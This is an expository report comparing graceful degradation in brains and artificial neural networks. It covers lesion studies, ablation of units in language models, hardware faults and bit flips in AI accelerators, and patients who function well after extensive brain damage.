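# How brains and artificial neural networks degrade under damage and perturbation

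## What it means for a brain or a network to degrade gracefully

Brains and artificial neural networks both store what they have learned in the connections among many simple elements. In a brain, the elements are neurons, which signal to one another across synapses. In an artificial network, they are units that each perform a small calculation, and each connection is a stored number called a weight. Psychologists and computer scientists have long claimed that knowledge spread over many connections survives the loss of some of them, and that performance falls gradually as parts fail instead of collapsing all at once. Engineers call this pattern graceful degradation.

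Engineers have a practical reason to want the claim to be true. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, point out that in a supercomputer with 705,024 processor cores, each lasting up to a million hours on average, one will fail about every hour and a half. Neurons die in a healthy brain without apparent loss of function, so perhaps a computer built on similar lines could also run on unreliable parts. The earlier findings that Kulakov and colleagues collect are mixed. One study found that a Hopfield network, an early model of memory, could tolerate losses of up to 40%, while another concluded that tolerance has to come from a suitable training scheme.

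### Where the claim comes from

The classic biological evidence comes from Karl Lashley, an American psychologist who trained rats to run mazes and then removed parts of their cortex, the outer layer of the brain. His 1929 book *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* reported the errors that rats made on three mazes of increasing difficulty after lesions of six sizes. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, a textbook account, a lesion's location generally made little difference, but its size mattered much more. Large lesions did the most harm on the hardest maze. Lashley removed 10% to 50% of the cortex, according to course notes from HBCSE, an Indian centre for science education.

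Lashley drew two principles from the results. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of any intact part to take over functions lost with another part. Mass action limits this capacity, since the efficiency of a complex function may fall in proportion to the extent of the injury. Mass action is in effect an early statement of a degradation curve, which plots performance against damage.

The curve is weaker evidence about how memories are stored than Lashley hoped. A rat in a maze uses touch, smell, hearing and vision, and some of his successors argued that it must learn many separate associations. Even if each association were stored in one small place, the curve could look the same, because a larger lesion would destroy more of them. Another explanation is that the cortex holds several copies of each memory. In a later work, *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley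 report that some functions decline with the extent of the lesion, whereas others have an all-or-nothing relation to a particular area. The rat evidence therefore supports gradual decline for some complex tasks but doesn't establish a general law of brains.

In 1986, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton described a mechanism for graceful degradation in the work that made "parallel distributed processing" a research programme in psychology. One of their examples is a small network that links the sight of a rose to its smell. Four input units represent the sight and four output units the smell, and every input unit connects to every output unit with a weight of plus or minus 0.25. When the full visual pattern arrives, each output unit receives four contributions of 0.25 in the same direction, which add up to full strength. If one input unit is silent, each output unit still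 moves in the right direction but reaches a strength of only 0.75, so the pattern for the rose's smell is weaker but recognisable. Removing units or random sets of connections has similar effects. They concluded that such a network degrades gracefully when it is damaged as well as when its input is incomplete.

The network in this example degrades gracefully in large part because all its weights have the same size, as a larger example will show.

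### Degradation, tolerance and the shape of the curve

*Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) formally defines graceful degradation as a gradual decrease in performance as the number of failures increases, without abrupt collapse. Traditional fault-tolerant systems, by contrast, typically work fully up to some threshold and then fail completely. The definition includes the number of failures but not which parts fail, which matters for almost everything in the rest of this report.

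Fault tolerance is a stricter property. Kulakov and colleagues use the term for a system that keeps operating to specification despite faults in its components. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), sets out the standard vocabulary of dependable computing, which distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as a memory cell that has flipped from 0 to 1, causes an error, which is an incorrect internal state. A failure is a departure from correct service that a user could notice. Many errors never cause a failure. When some functions fail and others continue, the system has suffered a partial failure and runs in a degraded mode.

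Damage to a system also differs from poor input. Kulakov and colleagues use "robustness" only for coping with noisy inputs and complain that people confuse it with fault tolerance. The 1986 account grouped incomplete input with damage. That is reasonable for a four-unit example, where silencing an input has the same effect as cutting its connections, but in a deep network the effects differ.

A plot of performance against the amount of damage can show three regimes. In the robust regime, added damage makes no measurable difference ("robust" here describes the curve, not tolerance of noisy input). In the gradual regime, each further loss lowers performance slightly. In the catastrophic regime, a small further loss removes most of the remaining performance. A fault-tolerant system stays in the robust regime for the faults its designers expected. A gracefully degrading system may leave that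 regime early, provided it never enters the catastrophic one. *Tolerance (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the systems-engineering handbook SEBoK, makes the same distinction in terms of how a system behaves near its boundary.

One network can produce more than one of these shapes. *Dynamical Alignment* (2025) randomly deleted from zero to 80% of the spikes in the hidden layers of a spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do, and evaluated the network ten times at each deletion rate. In one dynamical state, the network's performance held steady up to a threshold and was still fairly good with 40% of the spikes deleted. In another state, the network had already lost a lot of accuracy at 20%.

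*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) shows the catastrophic regime clearly. It masked critical units step by step in two models that describe images in words. In both models, language first deteriorated and then collapsed completely, at step 5 in LLaVA and step 1,200 in InstructBLIP. The experimenters had already identified these units as critical, so the results describe targeted damage, and random damage could have quite different effects.

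### The parts of a network

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) writes this sum as y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are inputs and the w's are weights. The unit then usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Removing a unit means fixing its output at zero. This has the same effect as deleting every weight connecting it to the next layer, so losing a unit is a special case of losing weights.

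Many deep networks have residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the layer's output. If the input is x and the layer computes f(x), the next layer receives x + f(x). If the layer is removed, the next layer still receives x, so the network may lose only a refinement of x. But residual connections also carry a badly wrong value to all the later layers.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks joined by residual connections. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward part expands the list of numbers at a position into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and then returns the list to its original length using a matrix of weights called the down-projection. The block adds the result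 to the residual path. In some language models, the down-projection contains a "super weight", a single weight whose removal destroys the model's ability to generate text.

### A thousand contributions

Suppose that a network's output is the sum of 1,000 contributions, one from each unit, and that 10 of the units fail at random.

If a network's 1,000 units contribute equally to its output, each supplies 0.1% of it, so losing any 10 units reduces the output by exactly 1%.

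Now suppose that one of the 1,000 units supplies the whole output. The chance that this unit is among the 10 that fail is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the network loses nothing. The mean loss is therefore 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100%, which is again 1%.

The average loss is 1% of the output however the units divide the work. Each unit fails with probability 1%, so on average the network loses 1% of what that unit supplies, and these average losses add up to 1% of the total output. The table includes an intermediate case, in which ten units supply a tenth each.

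| Who supplies the output | Chance of no loss | Mean loss | Standard deviation of the loss | Loss if the worst 10 units fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 units equally | 0% | 1% | 0 points | 1% |
| Ten units, a tenth each | 90.4% | 1% | 3.1 points | 100% |
| One unit | 99% | 1% | 9.9 points | 100% |

If a researcher damages many copies of each network and plots their average performance, the point will be the same for all three networks, even though only the first degrades gracefully. Each damaged copy of the last network either works perfectly or fails completely, so none performs at the average level.

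*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) treats the same two extremes in general form, letting each of n units fail independently with probability p. The mean loss is p in both cases. The variance is about p/n when all units contribute equally, and about p when one unit contributes everything. With p at 1% and n at 1,000, the standard deviations are roughly 0.3 and 10 percentage points. Some spread remains with equal contributions because the number of failures varies. Adding units therefore makes a network more predictable only if the new units also contribute. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n when failures are rare, layers are wide and neighbouring units in a layer compute similar things. Whether a given trained network meets the last condition has to be tested.

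They also propose a definition of fault tolerance that doesn't rely on average error. A network is (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the probability that random failures add ε or more to its error is at most δ. When this definition is applied to lost output in the table, which network is safer depends on how large a loss would do harm. If a user can't accept a loss of 5%, the network with ten carriers is the worst of the three, since it breaches that limit 9.6% of the time, against 1% for the network with a single carrier. If the limit is 50%, the ten-carrier network breaches it less than once in a hundred million draws, while the single-carrier network still does so 1% of the time.

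*On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) gives a reason to doubt that a trained network will share its work evenly across its units: if some units can fail without affecting the result, the designer could have left them out in the first place. Ordinary training rewards correct answers from the intact network and does not directly account for how well it would work with parts missing. Dropout, a training method that silences units at random, does encourage the network to share work among its units.

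The spread between random draws can be measured in working models. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damaged models that handle both text and images, and compared their mistakes with those of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. When the damage was added noise, the results had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 5.3%, and it hardly mattered which units within a layer the noise hit. The choice of units mattered a great deal when the damage set values to zero, where the coefficient of variation was 23.6%, so an average is less informative about individual results for that kind of damage.

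The example assumes that losses add up, which is an important simplification. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified four critical units in each of two small Llama language models and masked every subset of them. Masking one, two or three units did mild harm, so testing them one at a time would have made each seem nearly harmless to lose. But masking all four raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as much as five to six orders of magnitude.

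*ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of models built on maps of biological wiring, gives a way to measure such interactions. Let D be the degradation that a set of removals causes, and let A be the set of parts already gone. For two further parts i and j, the quantity is

γ = D(A) + D(A with i and j) − D(A with i) − D(A with j).

If the effects of the two losses add, γ is zero. A negative value means that the damage saturates, so the second loss does less harm than it would have done alone. A positive value means that the parts compensate for each other, so losing both does more harm than the sum of losing each alone. The four Llama units show a positive interaction, but only when all four are lost together, and *ApproxBrain* warns that tests on pairs can miss interactions among three or more parts.

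### What makes a comparison fair

Many claims that brains are tougher than computers compare different kinds of damage. *Wave-based Neuromorphic Circuit Networks* (2026), which describes an analogue circuit that computes with waves, contrasts brains that keep working after massive damage with digital hardware, where physical damage typically stops the whole network. The contrast is true but limited, because a broken processor halts the calculation of every unit at once, which is closer to cutting off a brain's blood supply than to killing some of its neurons. A fair test removes the same fraction of comparable parts, such as 5% of neurons and 5% of units, or 5% of synapses and 5% of weights.

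Comparing damage to equal fractions of a brain and a network can still mislead if the damage is laid out differently. Lashley cut out continuous areas of cortex, while most simulations scatter independent failures across the network. Bacellar and colleagues caution that their error formulas assume independent faults, and that correlated faults, such as the failure of a whole line of memory, can make a large shared distortion more likely. A surgical lesion is probably more like losing a block of neighbouring units than losing the same number at random.

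Measured tolerance also depends on how long the system has had to recover. The wave-circuit study disconnected 5% of the circuit's cells at random and then trained the damaged circuit, so its accuracy figures reflect relearning as well as tolerance. A patient examined months after a stroke has also had time to relearn. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) attributes the brain's resilience to dynamic rewiring and that of artificial networks to static redundancy, so a long delay before testing favours the brain unless the network may retrain too. In balanced spiking networks, the surviving units compensate at once, but retraining takes time, and *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* calls it "simply unimaginable" to stop a critical real-time system for that purpose. Avižienis and colleagues classify repair that requires an outside agent as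 maintenance rather than fault tolerance, so a brain's rewiring of itself would count as fault tolerance but an engineer's retraining of a network would not.

Finally, comparisons should match random damage with random damage and selected damage with selected damage, because the two can have very different effects on the same network. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers typically lose accuracy gracefully as changes to their weights accumulate, yet most of the 19 models they examined had at least one weight in which flipping a particular bit removed more than 90% of the accuracy. Investigators can find that bit because they can inspect, alter and restore every weight of a stored network. Nobody has such access to the neurons of a living human brain. Comparing a network's worst bit flip with a brain's average loss would therefore be biased in the brain's favor, since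 the brain's own worst small lesion may just be harder to find.

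## What fails in tissue and in chips, and how large a single fault can be

Parts of a brain fail constantly and parts of a computer rarely do, but a single fault can do more damage in a computer. A dead neuron only stops firing, whereas one faulty number in a chip can outweigh every correct number in the network. A comparison of the two therefore needs to include both how often faults occur naturally and the largest effect a single fault can have.

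### Losses in tissue

Healthy brains lose neurons slowly. Pakkenberg and Gundersen estimated in 1997 that the human neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, loses about 10% of its neurons between the ages of 20 and 90. With roughly 20 billion neurons at the start, that is about 80,000 a day, or nearly one a second. The study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they aged, so part of the difference may reflect smaller brains in earlier generations.

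A stroke kills neurons far faster than ageing does, and in one region. Most strokes begin when a clot blocks an artery and starves the tissue beyond it of oxygen. Jeffrey Saver calculated in 2006 that an untreated blockage of a large artery typically destroys 1.9 million neurons and 14 billion synapses a minute. Over ten hours, which he took as the usual length of such a stroke, about 1.2 billion neurons die, roughly as many as ordinary ageing removes in forty years. These averages are based on the typical volume of dead tissue and density of neurons, and individual strokes vary enormously.

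Most failures in a healthy brain happen without any cell dying. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the synapse only sometimes releases its chemical messenger. Allen and Stevens reported in 1994 that at individual synapses onto cells of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, more than half of the arriving spikes produced no response. They traced most of this unreliability to the randomness of the release itself.

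A neuron can cope with such synapses because it adds up signals from many of them. Suppose 100 synapses of equal strength each transmit with probability 0.4, independently of the others. On average 40 of them transmit, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 5. The total therefore usually stays within about an eighth of its mean, even though each synapse fails more often than it works. The closest equivalent to this random failure in artificial networks is dropout, but engineers normally switch it off once training ends.

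### Faults in chips, and what error correction does about them

Chip faults differ in how long they last. In a soft error, a particle passing through the silicon leaves a track of charge that can flip a stored bit, and writing the correct value back repairs the damage. A permanent fault, such as a wire stuck at 0, corrupts every calculation that depends on it. Ageing can cause permanent faults as transistors slow down and insulating layers degrade. Any of these faults may lead to silent data corruption, in which the program finishes normally but gives a wrong result.

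Error-correcting memory corrects most flipped bits before they cause harm. It stores extra check bits with the data, and each check bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In a scheme that Richard Hamming published in 1950, four data bits and three check bits occupy positions 1 to 7. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit at position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes. The labels of the failed checks add up to 6, which is the position of the bit to flip back.

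This scheme fails when two bits flip. If positions 3 and 5 both flip, checks 2 and 4 fail again, and the memory wrongly flips the correct bit at position 6. An extra check bit covering the whole word lets the memory detect that two bits have flipped, but not which two. Memory of this kind is fault-tolerant but does not degrade gracefully, because after a double flip it can only report an uncorrectable error, and the program usually has to stop.

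Error correction protects numbers only while they are stored in memory. If an arithmetic circuit produces a wrong sum, the memory stores that sum with valid check bits, so error correction does not detect the mistake.

The memory in AI accelerators needs this protection more than ordinary server memory does. Accelerators keep their weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. *RangeGuard* (2026) compares two large fleets whose memory had no error correction inside the chip, so raw errors were visible. ByteDance's 100,000 servers with conventional DDR4 memory averaged 0.07 errors per device per month. Huawei's 15,000 accelerators with HBM2 memory averaged 35, or 500 times as many. The fleets differ in other ways, and a few very bad devices can dominate a mean like this, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. Newer stacks correct many errors internally, but *The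 Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports a memory error rate per GPU 3.2 times as high on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100.

### Chips that compute wrongly without warning

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The industry expects 100 to 500 at most. Until recently, engineers expected radiation, ageing and unstable voltage to cause most errors in working chips. About 1,000 chips per million corrupt data silently, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms. Mitra and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because their tests can't exercise every circuit.

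Other fleets have similar numbers. Facebook, now Meta, began an investigation in 2018 that found hundreds of processors with the problem, according to *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts Meta's rate at about one machine in 1,000. Google keeps a changing pool of more than 3,000 suspect servers in quarantine, out of a fleet with many million processors, according to *ITHICA* (2026). Some of these servers may prove healthy, so the defect rate can't be calculated from the pool's size.

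A defective chip fails repeatedly. Among processors known to corrupt data, Mitra and colleagues measured a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days. They also added checks to thousands of training workloads on defective AI accelerators, covering 1% of the running time, and found a median rate of 916,000, or one every 45 days. They describe these rates as much higher than those of soft errors from radiation. Roughly one chip in a thousand silently corrupts data this often, while silent corruption is unlikely in a healthy chip on the ground.

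Ageing explains only part of this. Of the chips that Google returned to their makers for analysis, 29% had passed the maker's tests when new but now failed them, usually well before the end of their expected lives. In another 36% of cases, the maker could not reproduce any fault. Google chose to return the chips it found interesting, so the percentages don't describe defective chips in general, but they give some idea of how elusive the defects are. On one widely used platform, testing before the machines were put into use caught only 12% of the defective ones, and checks inside software services found the last 10%.

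Faults that are rare in any one chip are routine in training a large model, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would stop roughly every half hour, which matches an estimate cited in that paper. *RangeGuard* attributes 72 of the interruptions to memory errors that error correction could detect but not repair.

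The mix of faults varies between clusters. Memory errors made up 38.9% of the faults in ByteDance's production clusters, but only 11.8% in the 504-GPU cluster of newer B200 chips that *From Detection to Recovery* followed for 55 days. The largest category in that cluster was faulty links between GPUs, at 29.4%.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that silent corruption accounted for 1.4% of Llama 3's training interruptions, or about six. That number can include only corruption that somebody noticed. Google has reported silent corruption every week or two while training its Gemini models. A rough calculation from Google's fleet data gives a similar rate. Among 10,000 accelerators, about ten would be silently defective, and if each erred every 45 days, there would be a wrong output somewhere every four or five days. This calculation treats the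 median chip as typical and ignores the removal of bad chips. A wrong value during training can also end up in the weights, which is a different problem from a wrong value in a finished model.

### Accelerators in orbit

Radiation matters far more above the atmosphere. Google wants to know whether its AI accelerators, called TPUs, could run in satellites. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) put a TPU in a proton beam while it ran a transformer and other tests. They expected a chip in low orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, to absorb about 150 rad (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The stacked memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, but the chip showed no permanent failure from accumulated dose at 15,000 rad, the highest dose they tried.

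Momentary errors were a bigger concern than lasting damage. The TPU produced one silent error about every 17 rad, or one every six weeks at the orbital dose. The stacked memory reported an uncorrectable error once per 44 rad, or three or four times a year. Most silent errors came from the logic and the small memories on the processor itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a chip answering one query a second would give about one wrong result in 3 million. They consider this rate probably acceptable for running a model but leave open whether it is for training.

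A healthy TPU in orbit would have an estimated one silent error every six weeks, which is roughly the median rate for a defective accelerator on the ground. It would apparently be about as unreliable as the chips that Google removes from its data centres, although the two studies counted errors differently. The estimate also extrapolates from a proton beam to an environment that includes heavier cosmic rays.

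Flight data may soon test the estimate. Google launched a satellite with four TPUs on 1 October 2026 and hopes to operate it for a year (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). The chips run a small language model for up to 15 minutes at a time, because they are hard to cool in a vacuum. Beals (2026) announced the satellite's first answer at the end of October in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. Starcloud, which also plans computing in space, had launched an H100 in November 2025.

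Cheaper satellites have less protection. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) notes that the commercial hardware in small satellites typically has no error-correcting memory. It also warns that stacking memory chips makes one particle more likely to flip several neighbouring bits, the kind of error that simple error correction handles worst.

A momentary particle strike can cause a long run of errors. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a beam test of a small image classifier on a commercial chip with no added protection. The classifier was cycling through ten test pictures when it began naming a category that none of them belonged to, and it did this for 39 inputs in a row. The program kept running at its normal speed, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed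 nothing unusual. An average error rate per input would not show that the errors came in one unbroken run.

### One bit in one weight

How much a flipped bit matters depends on what the bit stands for. Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, several bits give an exponent E, and the rest give a fraction f between 0 and 1. The value is

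± 2^(E − bias) × (1 + f),

where the bias is a fixed number that allows for negative powers. The float16 format has 5 exponent bits, 10 fraction bits and a bias of 15. The bfloat16 format, which is common in AI, has 8 exponent bits, 7 fraction bits and a bias of 127.

A weight of 0.5 is 2⁻¹, and its stored exponent in float16 is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. In bfloat16, the same flip changes the stored exponent from 126 to 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the top fraction bit instead only increases the weight to 0.75.

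The integer format INT8, by contrast, stores a weight as a whole number of steps from −128 to 127. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 is 50 steps. The sign bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes the weight to −78 steps, or −0.78. This is the largest change that flipping a single bit can cause.

| Format | Bit that flips | A weight of 0.5 becomes | A weight of 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | top exponent bit | 32,768 | 0 |
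| bfloat16 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0 |
| float16 or bfloat16 | top fraction bit | 0.75 | 3 |
| INT8, step 0.01 | sign bit | −0.78 | (too large to store) |

In the last column, the same flip makes the weight smaller, because a weight of 2 or more already has a 1 in the top exponent bit. A weight of exactly 2 becomes 0, and in float16 a weight of 4 becomes about 0.00006. This effectively deletes the weight, which most networks can survive unless it is a super weight. If a weight is at least 1 but less than 2, the flip fills its exponent with ones, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. Software can check for both.

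Most trained weights are smaller than 1, so the top exponent bit is nearly always 0, and flipping that bit nearly always increases the weight's magnitude. In float16, changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

In INT8, many weights usually share a quantization step stored as a floating-point number, so a bit flip in the step rescales all of them.

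No single neuron or synapse can change its signal by such factors. A neuron needs about a millisecond after each spike before it can fire again, so its rate can't exceed roughly 1,000 spikes a second, and most cortical neurons can't sustain more than a few hundred. If a neuron that normally fires five times a second gets stuck at 500, it sends 100 times its usual signal. That is a serious malfunction, but the factor is far smaller than 65,536, let alone the 3.4 × 10³⁸ for bfloat16. Synaptic strength has a maximum too, because it depends on a limited number of receptor molecules. These limits on single cells and synapses don't stop a malfunction from spreading, as it does in an epileptic seizure, when overactive neurons make others overactive too.

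### Nineteen image classifiers in 2019

The arithmetic explains a result from Hong and colleagues that surprised many people. Earlier work had found that networks tolerated random errors. One image classifier lost no more than 5% of its accuracy when errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights. Hong and colleagues instead looked at the most damaging bit in each weight. They called a weight vulnerable if a single bit flip in it could cut the network's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value, for instance from 80% to below 72%.

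One study flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, in eight small networks that read handwritten digits. Testing every bit would have taken years for the largest networks, so the study sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the top exponent bit. Between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable in 18 of the 19 networks, and 99% were vulnerable in the other.

The sign of the weight accounts for much of this. Most of the networks used the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. A flip that makes a positive weight enormous also makes the unit's output enormous, which swamps everything else. A flip that makes a negative weight enormous usually makes the unit's sum very negative, so ReLU sets the output to zero. The network with 99% vulnerable weights used a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through. In the five networks with reported flip directions, every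 harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1, including almost 1.2 million flips in one network.

In VGG16, a large classifier, about 42% of the weights were vulnerable to a flip in the top exponent bit. That is one of 32 bits in each weight, so a random flip has about a 1.3% chance (42% ÷ 32) of doing this much harm. Most other flips have no noticeable effect.

Doubling a network's width did not change the share of its weights that were vulnerable, so the wider network had more vulnerable weights. Training with dropout lowered the share by only 6.3 percentage points at most. Dropout trains a network to tolerate missing contributions, but does not protect it against one that is a billion times too large.

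Capping each unit's output did help. When Hong and colleagues set the cap at 6, the vulnerable share in AlexNet, another well-known classifier, fell from 47% to 3%. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 57% to 40%, because the network had learned without a cap. Setting each layer's cap at the largest value that layer produced in normal use preserved accuracy and still reduced the vulnerable share to 5%. A small digit-reading network trained with the cap from the start lost no accuracy, and its vulnerable share fell from 50% to 1.4%.

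Storing weights as 8-bit integers worked even better in the one network tested, a digit reader called LeNet5, where the share dropped from 49% to zero. These networks are small by today's standards, and one digit reader is weak evidence for integer formats in general. But the arithmetic still applies, because the 2019 networks used 32-bit floating-point numbers, whose exponents have the same range as those of bfloat16. A cap on a unit's output limits it roughly as a maximum firing rate limits a neuron.

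### Flips while a language model is running

Bits can flip in a GPU's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers an instruction is working on, as well as in the memory that holds the weights. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped register bits in tests of six language models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 124 million and 3.2 billion weights. Registers contain memory addresses as well as the network's values, so this method reveals failures from corrupted addresses that tests on weights alone would miss.

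They counted two kinds of error separately. A detected error stops the program, usually because a corrupted address points to memory the program may not access. With a silent error, the model finishes, but its output differs from the correct one by at least one token (a word or piece of a word). This strict definition counts even a harmless change of wording as an error.

A comparison of bit positions used 500 runs for each of ten positions in a 32-bit register. Flips in bits 0 to 12 produced silent errors in under 1% of runs, and flips in bits 16 to 28 did so in 0.3% to 1.15%. At bit 30, the top exponent bit, the rate was 23.4% for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. Flips in bit 31, the sign bit, did far less damage. Detected errors did not follow this pattern and occurred in roughly 10% to 33% of runs wherever the flip landed. Even bit 0, the least significant, averaged 26.4%, probably because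 any change to an address, however small, makes it wrong.

A flip in the low bits stops the program quite often, so an experiment that counted only wrong answers would make those bits look harmless. For a chatbot, a crash may be better than a wrong answer, because the user knows that something went wrong and can ask again.

Chai and colleagues also traced 200 silent errors to their causes. Wrong numbers accounted for 89% and wrong addresses for the rest. In one case, a value of about 0.2 became 6.8 × 10³⁷. It grew by a factor of 2¹²⁸, as it should when the top exponent bit flips.

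When they flipped bits at random instead, a single flip caused a detected or silent error in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing an error, the chance that at least one of eight would do so is 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%. This is close to the measured rate, so there is little sign that the flips make each other worse.

Within each family, the larger model had fewer bad outcomes overall, but not reliably on particular tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger model in every family was less robust. The task comparisons are suggestive at best, because the method is so slow that they use only one question or passage from each dataset. Differences between the parts of a model were more consistent. An error that reached the final layer, which chooses the next token, was the most likely to change the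 output, and an error in a normalisation step, which rescales values to a standard range, was the least likely.

### What real faults look like

Researchers who flip one random bit in an experiment assume that real faults also flip one random bit. Tung and colleagues checked this for permanent faults by simulating the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU. They fixed one gate signal at a time at 0 or 1 and compared the results of 63 small test programs with the correct ones. The simulations took more than three million hours of simulator time and produced 600 million corrupted values.

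Half of those values (50.7%) were zero. Another 48.3% were ordinary but wrong numbers, and only 1% were infinities or "not a number". Software often checks for silent errors by looking for impossible values, but that check would miss nearly all of these. Single-bit flips never made up more than 40% of the ordinary wrong numbers, compared with 72% to 98% in reports from conventional processors. The exponent bits were the least likely to change, because the circuits that handle them are simpler.

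Permanent faults therefore look milder than you would expect from the arithmetic for a weight of 0.5. Corrupted values are typically missing or moderately wrong, and rarely gigantic. But the test programs wrote their results into memory initially filled with zeros, so a calculation that never happened left a zero. In a real program, it might leave a value from an earlier calculation, which could be worse.

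Corrupted results also tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address, because many parallel calculations share the same circuit. A fault in the control logic, which assigns work to the rest of the processor, often corrupted 20% to 75% of an entire processing block's output. Such a fault is more like a stroke, which damages all the tissue that one artery supplies, than the steady loss of single neurons in old age.

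## What brain lesions destroy and what they spare

The size of a brain lesion poorly predicts the harm it does. Some people hold conversations and look after themselves with much of one hemisphere destroyed, while a stroke the size of a pea can paralyse one side of the body. Cases of heavy damage with little disability support the claim that brains degrade gracefully, but how strongly they support it depends on how much tissue the person lost and how carefully their remaining abilities were tested.

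### Large losses with few symptoms

Silent strokes are the most common example of brain damage that goes unnoticed. In a 2007 review, Vermeer, Longstreth and Koudstaal reported that MRI scans show patches of dead tissue in about 20% of healthy elderly people who have never had a recognised stroke. Most of the patches are lacunes, small cavities 3 to 15 mm across. A round lacune 10 mm across takes up about half a cubic centimetre, or 0.04% of a typical brain. Although nobody noticed any symptoms, people with these lesions do slightly worse on tests of movement and thinking, and their risk of later dementia is more than double. Diseased blood vessels probably account for some of that extra risk.

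Patient CG, a former bank manager in Argentina, lost far more to a brain haemorrhage at 43 and a second stroke about seventeen months later. The damage covered parts of all four lobes of her right hemisphere and several smaller areas on the left. *A Lesion-Proof Brain?* (García, Sedeño and colleagues, 2017) maps it in detail but gives no volume. In tests roughly a year after the second stroke, CG performed about as well as healthy women on memory, attention, language, planning, taste and emotion. However, she had lost some feeling in her right hand, and she recognised only 42% of smells, against 88% for the comparison group. When two of the investigators visited her at home, she prepared drinks and snacks while talking with them.

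The tests may have missed some deficits, because each comparison group had only six to eight people. In one test, CG had to choose which of four words described the expression in a photograph of a person's eyes. She got 14 of 36 right, while the healthy women in the comparison group averaged 23.5. García and colleagues count her score as normal because the healthy women's scores varied so much. By the same criterion, a score of 9, the average result of guessing, would also have been normal. CG's preserved language is also less surprising than it sounds, since most right-handed people depend mainly on the left hemisphere for language, and most of her damage was on the right. Her case shows that an adult can live an ordinary life after extensive damage, but it doesn't show that she lost almost nothing.

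A standard test can miss a deficit even in a patient with a large lesion. *Unveiling residual, spontaneous recovery from subtle hemispatial neglect three years after stroke* describes GB, a woman whose stroke damaged a large area of her right hemisphere. A month later, she had a subtle form of neglect, a tendency to ignore one side of space, but she scored in the normal range on a standard set of tests for it.

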